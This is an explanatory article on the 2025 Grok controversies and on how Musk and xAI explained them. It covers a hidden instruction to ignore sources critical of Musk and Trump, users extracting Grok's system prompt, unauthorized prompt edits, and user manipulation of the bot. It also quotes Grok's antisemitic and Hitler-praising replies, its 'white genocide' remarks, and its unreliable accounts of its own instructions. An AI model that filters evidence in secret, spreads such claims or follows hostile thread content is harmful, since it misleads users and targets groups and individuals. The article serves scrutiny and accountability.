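# Elon Musk's and xAI's explanations of Grok's 2025 controversies

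## What a system prompt is, and the February 2025 instruction about Musk and Trump

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, the artificial intelligence company Elon Musk founded in March 2023. It first appeared that November and runs on X, Musk's social network, and on its own website and apps. xAI became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in February 2026 and has since changed its name.

Musk promotes Grok as a "maximally truth-seeking" AI, but four times in 2025 its behavior was hard to reconcile with that description. In February, it had an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In July, it praised Hitler, and that same month a new version looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Musk, xAI and its staff mostly attributed these incidents to technical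 causes. Judging their explanations requires knowing what goes into a Grok answer.

### Where an answer comes from

Grok's underlying model is a neural network that xAI trains on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Only xAI can change the model, and a new training run takes weeks or months and a great deal of computing power. When Jordan Peterson objected that Grok was giving him "woke" answers, Musk blamed training on an internet "overrun with woke nonsense", TechCentral reports. In mid-2025 he vowed to have Grok "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) quotes Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher whom Musk dismissed from Twitter in 2022, who thought this would be "fairly expensive" but that he might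 try it anyway.

The next step is fine-tuning, which trains the finished model further on chosen examples, often with people rewarding the answers the company prefers. It costs less than starting over and can take days or weeks. At xAI, staff known as tutors did this work. The internal documents behind Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* told them to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", and gave sample questions such as whether one may misgender Caitlyn Jenner to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. A company can also train its model on another model's outputs, which is called distillation. Musk, who calls OpenAI's models woke, said in court in April 2026 that xAI had "partly" done this with them.

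The Verge, in *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, describes a system prompt as a set of instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's messages. It is written in ordinary prose ("do this", "never do that"), and the user normally doesn't see it. An employee with the right access can add a sentence in minutes and change every conversation that starts afterwards. The addition doesn't change the neural network, so it has to counteract whatever the model learned in training.

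The rest of Grok's input comes from outside xAI. Grok can search the web and X while it composes an answer, and Columbia Journalism Review singled out this direct link to X as what set Grok 3 apart from other chatbots. Anyone who posts on X can therefore change the material Grok works from. The input also includes the user's question and earlier messages. When someone tags @grok, the account that replies publicly on X, the input can include a whole thread by strangers. That account has its own system prompt, so it can behave differently from the app.

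How quickly a behavior appears and disappears is a useful but rough clue to its cause. A behavior that appears overnight and is gone by the next morning almost certainly came from the prompt or from search, because nobody retrains a large model and then reverses the training that quickly. A lasting behavior is harder to trace, because it could come from training or from a line in the prompt that nobody has removed.

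### Musk's case for a truth-seeking AI

Musk objected to "woke" AI before Grok existed. In December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he posted a warning that The Daily Beast's *Why ‘Woke’ Chatbots Are the New Culture War Battlefields* quotes: "The danger of training AI to be woke—in other words, lie—is deadly." The following April, he told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he would build an alternative called "TruthGPT". Associated Press' *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023) reported his worry that ChatGPT "is being trained to be politically correct". In Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*, he described his own product as a "maximum truth-seeking AI" that would try to work out what the universe is really like. He said this "might be the best path to safety", since such an AI would be unlikely to wipe out humans,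 who are an interesting part of the universe.

He gave his reasons at more length in July 2023, when he introduced xAI in an audio discussion on Twitter. A transcript on Readwise contains three separate arguments.

One of Musk's arguments is that a superintelligence that wants to understand things would keep humanity around because humanity is more interesting than its absence. He likes Mars but considers it much less interesting than an Earth with people on it. He concluded that a maximally curious AI would be "pro-humanity", a phrase Fortune (2023) quoted from the same talk.

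Musk also objected to making an AI lie. He defined political correctness as "training an AI basically to not say what it actually thinks is true". His example was HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Its makers ordered it to bring the crew to the monolith without telling them about it, and it concluded that it should kill them and deliver the bodies. Musk's moral was "Basically, don't force the AI to lie".

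Musk also argued that programming a particular morality into an AI makes it easy to flip that morality into its opposite. AI researchers call this the Waluigi problem, after the villainous double of Nintendo's Luigi. In his view, physics has no such opposite, so an AI that holds to reality can't be inverted this way. For matters of opinion, he suggested conditional answers of the form "if you believe this, then that follows."

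The curiosity argument seems the weakest of these. Biologists find mice extremely interesting, but they still experiment on them and kill them. The HAL argument is stronger and much more relevant to Grok, because the people who give the orders are the ones at fault. But it depends on the assumption that a model has its own opinion, which political training then covers up. A model's views about living politicians come from its training text and fine-tuning, so removing one kind of fine-tuning doesn't reveal a neutral view underneath. Musk more or less concedes this when he complains about the internet.

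Musk has since put the doctrine more flatly: "Rigorous adherence to truth is the only way to build safe AI." In *Musk, Grok, and "rigorous adherence to truth"*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry, praised the line and hoped that Musk would one day hold himself to it. Marcus also asked Grok about Musk, and it described someone with "a casual disregard for vetting". A chatbot's opinion of its owner is poor evidence about the owner, but the answer does illustrate a problem xAI faced by early 2025, that its own chatbot would criticize Musk.

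### Grok 3 turns on its owner

xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025. At the launch Musk again called it a "maximally truth-seeking AI", and added: "even if that truth is sometimes at odds with what is politically correct". The statement is in The Star's *Musk launches ‘scary smart’ AI chatbot* (2025).

Within days, users were posting answers that Musk probably had not intended. Asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, Grok 3 named Donald Trump. Deccan Herald's *Musk's AI chatbot Grok names Tesla CEO, Donald Trump* (2025) summarizes its reasons as the Capitol riot, his attempts to overturn the 2020 election, and allegations of fraud and sexual misconduct. When The Verge asked instead who deserved it purely for their influence over public discourse and technology, Grok answered "Elon Musk". ChatGPT declined to name anyone.

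Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI and its head of engineering, called this a "really terrible and bad failure". By Friday 21 February, Grok was replying that as an AI it was not allowed to make that choice. The Decoder reported in *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) that xAI had fixed the problem by adding a line to the system prompt, and had promised a proper fix once the team found the root cause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Grok Grok* (2025) that the line was missing on the 20th and there on the 21st. It matched the viral question so closely that tiny changes in the question's wording got around it.

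A commenter under Mowshowitz's post offered a guess about why a chatbot built to be un-woke answered this way. The commenter suggested that Musk had assumed other companies' staff were deliberately training left-wing politics into their models, so he told xAI to leave that step out, and Grok ended up with the ordinary lean of internet text. The commenter admitted to having no specific evidence, and added that other chatbots' answers, which are now all over the web, could have had the same effect. The explanation is plausible and fits what Musk told Peterson. The lean was also less uniform than the screenshots suggested. The Decoder pointed out that Grok's answers changed with the phrasing, and that users could also find it defending Musk and Trump.

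### "Ignore all sources"

That weekend, a user on X asked Grok who the biggest spreader of disinformation on the platform was and told it to "print out all instructions" it followed in finding an answer, according to eWeek. The reply included the rule "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." VentureBeat credits the screenshots to an account called Wyatt Walls, which posts about AI and law. MacRumors' *Grok AI Caught Hiding 'Misinformation' References to Musk and Trump* (2025) reports that other users found the same instruction by switching on Grok's "Think" setting, which displays the reasoning trace, a record of the steps the model goes through before it answers.

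The line, which The Decoder placed among Grok's search instructions, told Grok to discard results that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Some of the first reports described it more broadly, as a ban on mentioning the two men. The actual line was in a way worse, because Grok would still appear to answer from a normal search and readers couldn't tell that evidence from one side had been left out, whereas a refusal would at least have shown them that something was off limits.

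The instruction worked badly, though. In one exchange Grok still called Musk a "notable contender" for the title, according to the Business Insider report excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Grok Briefly Censored Criticism of Musk and Trump* (2025). This is roughly what one would expect from a rule that filters search results but doesn't change the trained model.

The behaviour was also brief. TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions* (2025) records that its reporters reproduced it once and that Grok was naming Trump again by Sunday morning, 23 February.

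### Babuschkin's account

Babuschkin gave xAI's explanation in a series of posts on X that Sunday. He wrote that an employee had changed the prompt in a way "they thought would help without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said the employee had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He called the change "obviously not in line with our values" and said xAI reverted it as soon as users pointed it out. He also wrote that "Elon was not involved at any point." The fullest version is in The Independent's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI was specifically instructed*.

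Musk appears to have made no public comment on the line, and xAI's press representatives did not immediately respond to Fortune (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). So the whole explanation comes from one executive's posts.

Outsiders could verify that the instruction existed and that it was gone by Sunday. Babuschkin's word is the only evidence for the employee's identity, the motive and Musk's lack of involvement. He did give his account quickly, and Mowshowitz gives xAI "serious props" for owning up when it could have denied everything.

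The employee's background at OpenAI explains very little. Babuschkin had worked there too, as he mentioned at xAI's launch in 2023, and it isn't obvious why someone fresh from a rival company would care whether a chatbot was rude about Musk. Mowshowitz thinks the employee had absorbed xAI's culture, and describes the edit as "anticipatory compliance to perceived executive intent", meaning that employees do what they think executives want without being told. He has no inside evidence for this. But xAI had just added a hurried line to the prompt to stop embarrassing answers about the same two men, and a new employee could easily have taken that for the company's usual method. Some support for his view of the culture came a year later, when The Decoder reported on former xAI staff and quoted the advice "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants." If xAI worked that way in early 2025,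 "Elon was not involved" could be true and still leave out the main reason for the edit, which is that the employee thought Musk would want it.

The admission about process is more damaging than anything about the employee, because if Babuschkin's account is right, one recent hire could rewrite the instructions of a chatbot that had just reached the top of Apple's app store. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked publicly whether people could really change Grok's system prompt without review. Another X user, Chet Long, replied that of course they couldn't, and that Babuschkin was doing damage control. The Decoder reported that reviewers did check the prompt before a larger update went live, but missed the line. That would not be obviously better than having no review, since the line named Musk, the company's owner. No public evidence settles which version is right. If Babuschkin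 was candid about the lone employee, however, the safeguard was missing, and he seems to have treated that as the smaller matter.

He replied that public scrutiny was the safeguard. "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason", he wrote, adding that users should be able to see what xAI asks of Grok. Users had seen the instruction and complained, and xAI had removed it, so he concluded, "If you ask me, the system is working as it should."

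xAI's claim to openness has some merit, since a line like the one about Musk and Trump might have stayed in for months at a company that guards its prompts closely. But xAI had not published the prompt in February. Users extracted it by coaxing Grok into repeating it, even though it contained a line against showing it. Babuschkin said that line was only there to stop Grok from giving out its instructions unasked. Mowshowitz partly accepts this, but points out that xAI could have told Grok to reveal them only on request.

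An extracted prompt comes from the live system, but a model can garble or invent text when it recites. The February instruction is well supported because many users extracted the same words and Babuschkin confirmed them. A published prompt, which xAI began to offer on GitHub only after the May episode, avoids recitation errors, but it shows what the company chose to post and is only as current as its last update. Published and live prompts can therefore differ. In July the programmer Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that wording xAI had just blamed for that month's trouble did not appear in the published history. He also noted that Babuschkin's post about not protecting prompts had since disappeared. Babuschkin left xAI that August to work on AI safety, and Musk thanked him warmly, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Igor Babuschkin, co-founder of Elon Musk's xAI,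 is leaving the company* (2025).

Publishing a system prompt also reveals only the changes made in the prompt itself. In April 2025 The Decoder again asked Grok who was the biggest spreader of misinformation on X, and Grok no longer named Musk or Trump. It called the matter inconclusive and questioned what counts as misinformation, much as Musk does. Grok 2 and Grok 3 both kept to this position when The Decoder rephrased the question or asked follow-up questions. The Decoder took the consistency as a sign of a deliberate change, but this time it had no line in the prompt to cite as evidence.

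## The May 2025 replies about "white genocide" and xAI's account of an unauthorized change

On Wednesday 14 May 2025, @grok began answering ordinary questions on X with remarks about the killing of white farmers in South Africa. A baseball podcast asked it for the statistics of Gunnar Henderson, the Baltimore Orioles player. Grok gave a figure for his season, then discussed farm attacks and "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid song about white farmers. The full reply is in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*. Another user asked how many times the television network HBO had changed its name. Grok answered that it had done so twice since 2020, then started a new paragraph about "white genocide" (Nolan and Smith, 2025, *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*).

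Grok seemed to bring up "white genocide" almost regardless of the question. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got a reply on that subject, according to the Associated Press story in Newsday (2025). Gizmodo's *Grok AI Is Replying to Random Tweets With Information About ‘White Genocide’* reports the same result with a picture of a puppy. It also reports normal answers about an article from Time and a famous joke post about spending $3,600 on candles, so the behavior was very common but not universal. It faded within hours, and X deleted many of the replies.

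In most of the published examples, Grok does not assert that a genocide is happening. In the HBO reply, it wrote that courts and experts attribute the attacks to general crime, then called itself "skeptical of both narratives". The reply is still misleading because it presents a debunked claim as an open dispute.

A carelessly written line in the system prompt would explain the off-topic answers well. The model receives an instruction about South Africa there even when someone asks about baseball, and unless the instruction is limited to relevant questions, the model may treat it as part of every task. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media he thought xAI was just putting text about "white genocide" in front of whatever users sent. He argued that a subtler change to the neural network would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer.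 Golbeck pointed to how similar the replies were, since a chatbot's wording and arguments normally vary.

Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also suspected the prompt, but he said a botched round of fine-tuning could have made the model apply a newly learned pattern everywhere. He mentioned a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* explains that Anthropic did this by finding and amplifying the parts of the network that represent the bridge, which takes far more work than editing a prompt.

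Experiments support the simpler explanation. Foulds, Feldman and Pan report in *Grok's 'white genocide' responses show how generative AI can be weaponized* that independent researchers got similar replies by adding an instruction before the user's question that told the model to treat the claims as true and cite the song. An instruction like this is therefore enough to produce such replies, but xAI has never released the one it says caused them.

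### The claim and Musk's statements about it

"White genocide" is a far-right conspiracy theory that someone is deliberately exterminating white people. In the South African version, white farmers are supposedly being murdered because of their race. Farm murders happen, but Nolan and Smith cite police data suggesting that attacks affect all racial groups and that most attackers want to steal. They also cite a 2018 analysis by the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights group, which found that white South Africans make up a smaller share of murder victims than of the population.

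Musk grew up in South Africa and has repeatedly promoted the claim of a white genocide there. He has accused the country's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people" (Philstar, 2025). On 24 March 2025 he complained that the "legacy media" never mention white genocide in South Africa. A user asked Grok to check this, and it answered that no trustworthy sources backed him up.

Grok contradicted Musk again the day before the strange replies began. Musk had shared a video of a road lined with white crosses, with the words "So many crosses", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*. The original poster claimed that each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. When users asked Grok about this, it replied that the crosses commemorated farmers of all races. On 14 May, when the user from March asked whether anything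 had changed, Grok still found no credible evidence for Musk's claim, so the new instruction, whatever it was, didn't reliably make Grok agree with him.

On 12 May, the first group of Afrikaners, the white minority descended mostly from Dutch settlers, landed in the United States as refugees. Trump had halted refugee arrivals from elsewhere but said Afrikaners faced a "genocide", which the South African government strongly denies. Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025) linked Grok's behavior to the refugees' arrival and to Musk's attacks on his home country.

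### xAI's statement and its promises

xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and Musk's opponent in court, wrote that he was sure xAI would "provide a full and transparent explanation soon", then parodied Grok by swerving into "white genocide" himself.

xAI's account on X posted an explanation late on Thursday 15 May, which VentureBeat reproduces in full. xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to @grok's prompt at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", violating the company's "internal policies and core values". It also said that someone had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes. In February, Babuschkin had blamed an employee who edited the prompt without asking anyone. By May, xAI claimed to have a review process, but it evidently didn't stop a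 second edit.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could no longer edit the prompt without review, and it would have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

The extra checks address the failure most directly, but outsiders can't see whether they exist. Outsiders can more easily see whether xAI publishes its prompts, but publication would have done little about the May edit, because someone who bypasses review is unlikely to post the new text on GitHub first. Public prompts are more useful for examining the instructions that a company has approved. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, cautiously welcomed publication but thought it might be "transparency theater" that would end once it embarrassed Musk.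 She also wanted companies to disclose manual changes to a model's behavior after training. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone else asked xAI to be open about controls beyond the prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

xAI did begin publishing prompts that Thursday. In November, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited it with regular releases covering Grok 3, Grok 4 and the @grok account. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, found no such openness at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. This is a real point in xAI's favor. But staff updated the files by hand, and after finding a gap that July, Willison urged the company to make the repository update automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt.

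It is less clear whether xAI has kept the published prompts up to date. The collection appears to have still been public in 2026, based on SourcePulse's directory page *grok-prompts*, but its contents may have been outdated. Willison (2026) called Anthropic "the only major AI lab" that publishes the prompts for its chat products. He knew about xAI's collection, so he may have considered it outdated or not counted xAI as a major lab.

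### Grok's account of its own instructions

Before xAI commented, Grok had responded to Fortune that its "creators at xAI" had explicitly directed it to accept "white genocide" as real and to treat "Kill the Boer" as racially motivated. Many people took this response as a confession.

But a chatbot asked about its instructions may be inventing a plausible answer or repeating one it found online. CNBC Africa reports that Grok's explanations to CNBC referred to posts by X users and to press coverage, and that it said the circumstances suggested "a deliberate adjustment". Grok would not have needed to infer this from the news if it could read the instruction. By Thursday morning, it was telling CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote such ideas. Grok also told Fortune that the fault had already been fixed, and if xAI had removed the instruction by then, Grok could no longer read it.

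Grok also gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the text of the changed prompt. Platformer warned against trusting that text, and nobody at xAI has confirmed its wording, unlike that of the February instruction.

xAI's statement does confirm part of what Grok claimed, namely that somebody had changed its prompt to make it answer a political question in a particular way. It leaves open whether the line told Grok to accept the genocide claim. And while Grok blamed its "creators", xAI maintained that the person responsible had acted without authorization.

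### Who changed the prompt

xAI never named the person or gave a motive. It didn't publish the altered line or explain how anyone got around the review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that it was also silent about what happened to the staff involved.

Many reports blamed a "rogue employee", and CNN attributed the phrase to xAI. The phrase isn't in xAI's statement, although the company's promise to stop employees from making unreviewed changes strongly implies that an employee was responsible. @grok used the phrase that evening in a joking reply, in which it claimed to have followed its script "like a good AI".

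Musk had not commented when Platformer published its account, though he had posted several more claims about South Africa the day after the incident. No later comment from him on the edit seems to have surfaced. Later scrutiny of xAI's safety practices, including in legal proceedings, does not appear to have identified who edited the prompt. Musk failed to keep the company's safety record out of his trial against OpenAI in April 2026, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). That June, a former engineer, Devin Kim, sued xAI, alleging that it had fired him for raising concerns about Grok, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) covers testimony about Grok's risks that a former xAI engineer gave to the New York City Council in October.

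An employee could therefore have acted alone. Gizmodo suggests that staff may have seen Grok correcting Musk and wanted to tilt it in his favor, much as Mowshowitz suspected in February. VentureBeat also considers it possible that a disgruntled employee was making a statement, or that an experiment went wrong. A saboteur would have had good reason to make the result this conspicuous, but a hurried attempt to please Musk could have turned out just as badly.

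Gizmodo leans toward the view that Musk ordered the change but admits it has no proof. Its best evidence is a precedent from 2023, when a Super Bowl post by President Joe Biden got 29 million views and Musk's got 9 million. Musk flew back to Twitter's headquarters and demanded changes to the algorithm, and users soon saw a flood of his posts. Gizmodo also points out that 3:15 AM in California was early afternoon in Qatar, where Musk was traveling with Trump, though at most this shows that he was probably awake.

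When a Rolling Stone writer asked @grok whether Musk was the culprit, it replied that the boss wouldn't need to "sneak around". Grok had no inside knowledge, but the argument is reasonable, because Musk could presumably have had the change approved. Still, an employee carrying out an urgent order from him might have skipped the review, and the company could have called the edit unauthorized afterwards. The timing makes it hard to believe the edit was unrelated to Musk's posts about South Africa, but it is equally consistent with an order from him and with an employee trying to please him unasked.

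xAI traced the fault to Grok's prompt. Outsiders can also influence a chatbot through data poisoning, which means planting text where the chatbot will train on it or find it in a search. That might explain an odd answer about refugees, since X was full of posts about Afrikaners that week, but it doesn't explain why Grok raised the subject when people asked about Gunnar Henderson.

### The Holocaust answer

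On Thursday 15 May, the day after the replies about South Africa, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok gave the established figure of around six million and attributed it to "mainstream sources", but said it was skeptical "without primary evidence" because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". It also called the scale of the tragedy "undeniable" and condemned the genocide, but PolitiFact classed the answer as unfounded Holocaust denialism. The Independent (2025) noted that the US State Department's definition of denial includes grossly minimizing the number of victims.

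The next day, @grok blamed the unauthorized change of 14 May for leading it to question mainstream narratives, according to Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025). But another @grok reply, quoted by Futurism, defended the answer as "nuanced, not skeptical". The Decoder reported that, as of 19 May, xAI had not clarified whether the two incidents were connected.

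The Decoder thought the prompt change might also explain Grok's Holocaust answer. The prompt text that Grok had given Tufekci reportedly told it to doubt mainstream narratives in general, and Grok could have applied this to the Holocaust without anyone intending it. This explanation depends on the text being genuine. The dates also raise doubts, since the Associated Press dated the fixes to Wednesday and the Holocaust answer came on Thursday. According to @grok, xAI had corrected the problem "by May 15", but the company itself did not say when it made the fix.

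The prompts that xAI published that same Thursday suggest another cause. They included instructions to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", wording very close to that of the Holocaust answer. The puppy reply had also included a warning about mainstream sources. If those lines were already in use, the instructions xAI had approved could have produced the Holocaust answer without a rogue employee's involvement. The Decoder found that by 21 May Grok was relying on mainstream academic sources for questions about both the Holocaust and South Africa.

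## The July 2025 antisemitic replies and the explanations Musk and xAI gave

In June 2025 an X user asked Grok about political violence in the United States, and it answered that right-wing violence had been "more frequent and deadly". On 17 June Musk called this a "major fail" and "objectively false", wrote that "Grok is parroting legacy media", and said he was working on it. *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025) reports the exchange.

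Four days later Musk asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in Grok's training. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) lists some of the replies, including claims that secondhand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man. Others offered Holocaust denial, according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender*. CBS News notes that nobody outside xAI knows whether any of these replies went into the training data.

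On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". He didn't say how, though he had earlier promised to retrain it because it had learned from "far too much garbage" (Ha, 2025, *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'*).

xAI then rewrote Grok's public system prompt on Sunday 6 July, at 7:01 PM Eastern time. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* quotes the new lines. One told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Another said that it "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. When the New York Times repeated the question about political violence, Grok now associated the left with more incidents, according to The Decoder.

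### What Grok posted on 8 July

Many of Grok's antisemitic replies on Tuesday 8 July started with a troll account named Cindy Steinberg, which had called children killed in the Texas floods "future fascists". Grok treated the account as genuine. It wrote that people with surnames like Steinberg kept appearing in left-wing activism, and repeatedly used "every damn time", a phrase that antisemites post in response to Jewish names. When a user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with the problem, Grok named Adolf Hitler. Asked why, it described camps and praised their thoroughness.

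Grok also called itself "MechaHitler", after a robotic Hitler in the 1992 video game *Wolfenstein 3D*, and later described the name as satire. In another thread it claimed that a woman in a video still was celebrating the flood deaths. Michigan Public reports that what appears to be the same video was on TikTok as early as 2021. Other users got Grok to explain how to break into the home of Will Stancil, a Minnesota attorney and former Democratic candidate, and to write about raping him.

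Turkey blocked Grok for insulting President Erdoğan, and Poland reported xAI to the European Commission over remarks about Prime Minister Donald Tusk and other politicians, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler*. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, dropped Grok from a contract offering shortly before announcing it. The official reason is unclear, but Futurism's *Dampened Enthusiasm* presents the decision as a consequence of the MechaHitler incident. The damage to xAI's federal business was limited. On 14 July xAI announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, as Mathews (2025) reports in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, and in September the GSA offered Grok to agencies for 42 cents per agency.

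### The explanations of 8 to 13 July

At about 6 PM Eastern on 8 July, @grok called its earlier posts "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration" and condemned Nazism. Grok may have made up this explanation itself. Around 7 PM the account posted a more official statement, which said that xAI was removing the posts and had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", and that feedback from users helped the company "update the model where training could be improved". xAI had disabled @grok's replies by then, so an employee probably wrote this statement. If so, the company's first explanation hinted at a problem in training.

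Musk's first comment, on 9 July, was "Never a dull moment on this platform." He also replied "Touché", with a laughing emoji, to a joke that xAI's senior AI engineer was Kanye West, the rapper who had released a song called "Heil Hitler" that year. TheWrap's *Elon Musk Blames X’s Antisemitic AI Meltdown on Grok* includes both posts. He then wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". In a later post he blamed a "system prompt regression" for letting people manipulate it. Programmers call it a regression when a change breaks something that used to work, so Musk was admitting that xAI had made a mistake, though he still held that users had exploited it.

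Musk was partly right that users manipulated Grok. In *No, Grok, No*, Mowshowitz describes an exchange that seems to have pushed Grok to choose between "MechaHitler" and a mocking Jewish counterpart, so Grok probably didn't come up with the name. He also warns that messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, which a screenshot won't show. But he thinks no other chatbot would have fallen for the MechaHitler question. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, says that Musk "isn't necessarily wrong" but that manipulation doesn't fully explain the pro-Nazi posts. Grok wrote some of them without being asked for pro-Nazi content.

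xAI posted a long apology on the @grok account in the night of 11 to 12 July. It apologized for "horrific behavior" and blamed old code that had put outdated instructions back into Grok's prompt. The cause, it said, was "independent of the underlying language model".

In posts on 12 and 13 July, Musk talked about the model, complaining about the political slant of the internet text that chatbots learn from and saying it was hard to correct this without getting MechaHitler instead. He could have been describing a wider problem than the one on 8 July, so his posts don't strictly contradict the apology, but they fit poorly with its statement that the model had nothing to do with the incident.

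### How xAI says it happened

According to xAI, an update to "an upstream code path" went live at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July. That code runs before the model and assembles the model's instructions. The update unexpectedly added a block of old instructions to whatever else Grok was reading, and it stayed live for 16 hours.

xAI's staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July. To find the cause they ran ablations, tests that remove one part at a time, here single lines of the prompt, to see what changes. They blamed three lines. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and to reflect them in its answer. The last told it to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging" without repeating what the post already said.

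xAI said that these lines made Grok set aside its "core values" to be engaging, and reinforce whatever leanings users had already brought to a thread, including hate speech. It picked out the line about tone in particular, because it led Grok to go along with earlier posts when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

The Steinberg replies show how this could work. Angry users tag @grok under a post that mocks dead children. The model receives their thread with instructions to match its tone, sound like an engaging person and not worry about offending people. Someone asks which historical figure could deal with such people, which practically invites an extreme answer, and Grok gives one. That reply becomes part of the thread whose tone Grok is supposed to match in its next answer. Mowshowitz describes a similar spiral, in which a model that has started producing ugly text predicts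 what a writer of such text would write next.

xAI deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the system around them and reran the threads that had caused the trouble. It also promised to publish the new prompt. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) records that @grok, once back online, told a user who wanted the old version that xAI had fixed "a bug".

The apology is much more detailed than xAI's May statement and quotes the instructions at fault. It also shows a gap in the remedies xAI promised in May, because requiring someone to review every prompt edit does little if other software can add instructions without anyone editing the prompt.

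### Checking the timeline

Sixteen hours after 11 PM Pacific on 7 July is 3 PM on 8 July, which agrees with xAI's statement that it disabled @grok at about 3:13 PM. The times also imply that disabling the chatbot stopped the posts, since xAI had not yet removed the instructions. Even if staff first noticed the problem just before noon, Grok kept posting for another three hours. Two months earlier, xAI had promised a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

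Grok was already posting antisemitic material before the update, which is a more serious problem for xAI's explanation. When a user asked whether a particular group was behind the "subversive" themes in Hollywood films, Grok answered "Yes, Jewish executives", and added that critics linked their "overrepresentation" to progressive content. Axios dates the reply to 5 July and a news report in the AI Incident Database dates it to 6 July, both at least a day before the faulty update. The Verge places it before the new public prompt as well. In June, according to eWeek, Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" over the media antisemitic.

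Something had probably changed by that weekend, and xAI's account of 7 July can't explain it. The obvious candidate is the improvement to Grok that Musk announced on 4 July, but nobody outside the company knows what it was. It could have been fine-tuning, a change in how Grok picked its sources, or instructions that xAI didn't publish. Mowshowitz noticed that Grok was drawing confident conclusions from very few sources. For example, it called electing more Democrats "detrimental" based on the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

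In xAI's defense, the Hollywood reply was much milder than what followed. The question was leading, and Grok attributed the reply's worst claims to "critics". Grok also wasn't simply repeating Musk's views, since that same weekend it said that cuts he had promoted contributed to the flood deaths. The published examples of Hitler praise date from 8 July, within the 16-hour period xAI cited. The apology may therefore explain why Grok's behavior got so much worse that day, though it doesn't explain where the antisemitism came from.

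### The old instructions and the approved ones

xAI called the restored instructions "deprecated", meaning that it had retired them. At least one had been in official use very recently: the line about being "extremely skeptical" of mainstream sources, which xAI had published in May. That supports xAI's claim that the text was left over from an earlier version. It also means that the company had approved part of the material it was now apologizing for, although this wasn't one of the three lines it blamed.

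The approved prompt of 6 July pushed Grok in much the same direction as the restored one. Telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, as the approved prompt did, is close to telling it not to fear offending the politically correct. The approved prompt differed in requiring claims to be well substantiated, but this is a weak safeguard in a chatbot that uses a think tank's opinion or a troll's post as evidence. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that informs people about AI, considered the new prompt more aggressive than the previous one.

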